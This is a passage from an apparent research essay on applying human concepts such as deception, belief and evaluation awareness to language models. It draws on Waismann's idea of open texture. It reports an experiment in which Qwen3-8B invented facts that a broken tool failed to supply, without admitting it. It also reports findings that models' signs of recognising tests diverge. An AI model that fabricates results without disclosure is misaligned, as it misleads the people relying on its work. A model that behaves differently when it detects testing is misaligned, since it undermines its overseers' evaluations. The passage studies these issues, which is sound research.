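One way around these difficulties is to test a narrower label. Smith and colleagues consider looking for statements that a model knows to be false, whatever its intentions, though they point out that this still requires knowing what the model believes. Bazzani and Mossing tested for fabrication, which is easier to check. They gave the model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept those in which it reliably invented the missing fact without admitting it. A judge then decided whether NLA descriptions of the invented passage indicated a fabrication.

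Applying the label "fabricated" requires no theory of intention, because the tool never supplied the fact. Bazzani and Mossing sampled 48 descriptions for each case and reported the share that indicated fabrication, which kept the false-positive rate at about 1 per cent. If they had counted a case as positive whenever at least one description indicated fabrication, the rate would have risen to about 38 per cent, assuming independent errors. The results still varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

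### Concepts made for people

Words such as "aware" and "deceive" developed for describing people, and sometimes animals. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that nearly all words for things in the world have "open texture". We can use "cat" for years without difficulty and then meet an animal that looks and purrs like a cat but grows to a gigantic size. Our use of the word doesn't settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because nobody had thought of the case. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes Waismann as explaining that such terms are "non-exhaustive", meaning that we can't foresee all the conditions in which we will use them.

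A word with open texture can be clear in every case so far and still be unclear in a new one, so drawing exact boundaries around the existing cases may not help with the next. This differs from the vagueness of "related to pizza", which already has borderline cases on an ordinary menu.

Models can show one sign of believing that they are being tested without showing the others, whereas in people these signs usually go together. A candidate in an exam hall will say that it is an exam, work as if someone will mark the answers, and recognise an exam paper. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was significant. After some rewrites of the prompts, probes on the models' activations still distinguished evaluation from deployment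 almost perfectly, but the models themselves did worse than chance when asked which it was.

It is unclear whether such a model is aware of being evaluated, because it has one of the usual signs of awareness very strongly and lacks another. Our use of "aware" for people gave us little reason to consider this combination. It differs from a borderline case on a single scale, such as a man of medium height. Smith and colleagues describe similar difficulties with belief in general. A model's apparent beliefs shift with its prompt far more than an animal's do, nobody is sure what drives to attribute to it, and in a conversation it can act only through words, so no other behavior can show which of two contradictory statements it believes.

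*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for treating open texture as the possibility of vagueness and for failing to separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. For a tester, the distinction between meaning and knowledge is the difference between an absolute borderline case and a relative one. Prompts with conflicting formats could show what a model's state responds to, but no experiment will settle which signs are needed for the word "awareness" to apply.

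There may also be no single correct description of what the model believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home but may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Several descriptions of that person's belief would predict their behaviour equally well. Likewise, "this scenario is artificial" and "someone is testing me" might predict the same behaviour from a model in every situation that researchers care about. If so, testers could not tell Šekrst and Geld's two explanations apart.

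Until researchers find a difference, they can report what they measured instead of choosing between the two. Nayan and colleagues recommend saying which kind of awareness a safety claim relies on. The labels "the NLA's descriptions name a benchmark", "the model refuses more often when told that a grader will assess its answer" and "the model writes that this is a test" have different potential falsifiers. A model can satisfy any one without the others, and a tester who finds a new combination can report it without deciding whether to call it awareness.
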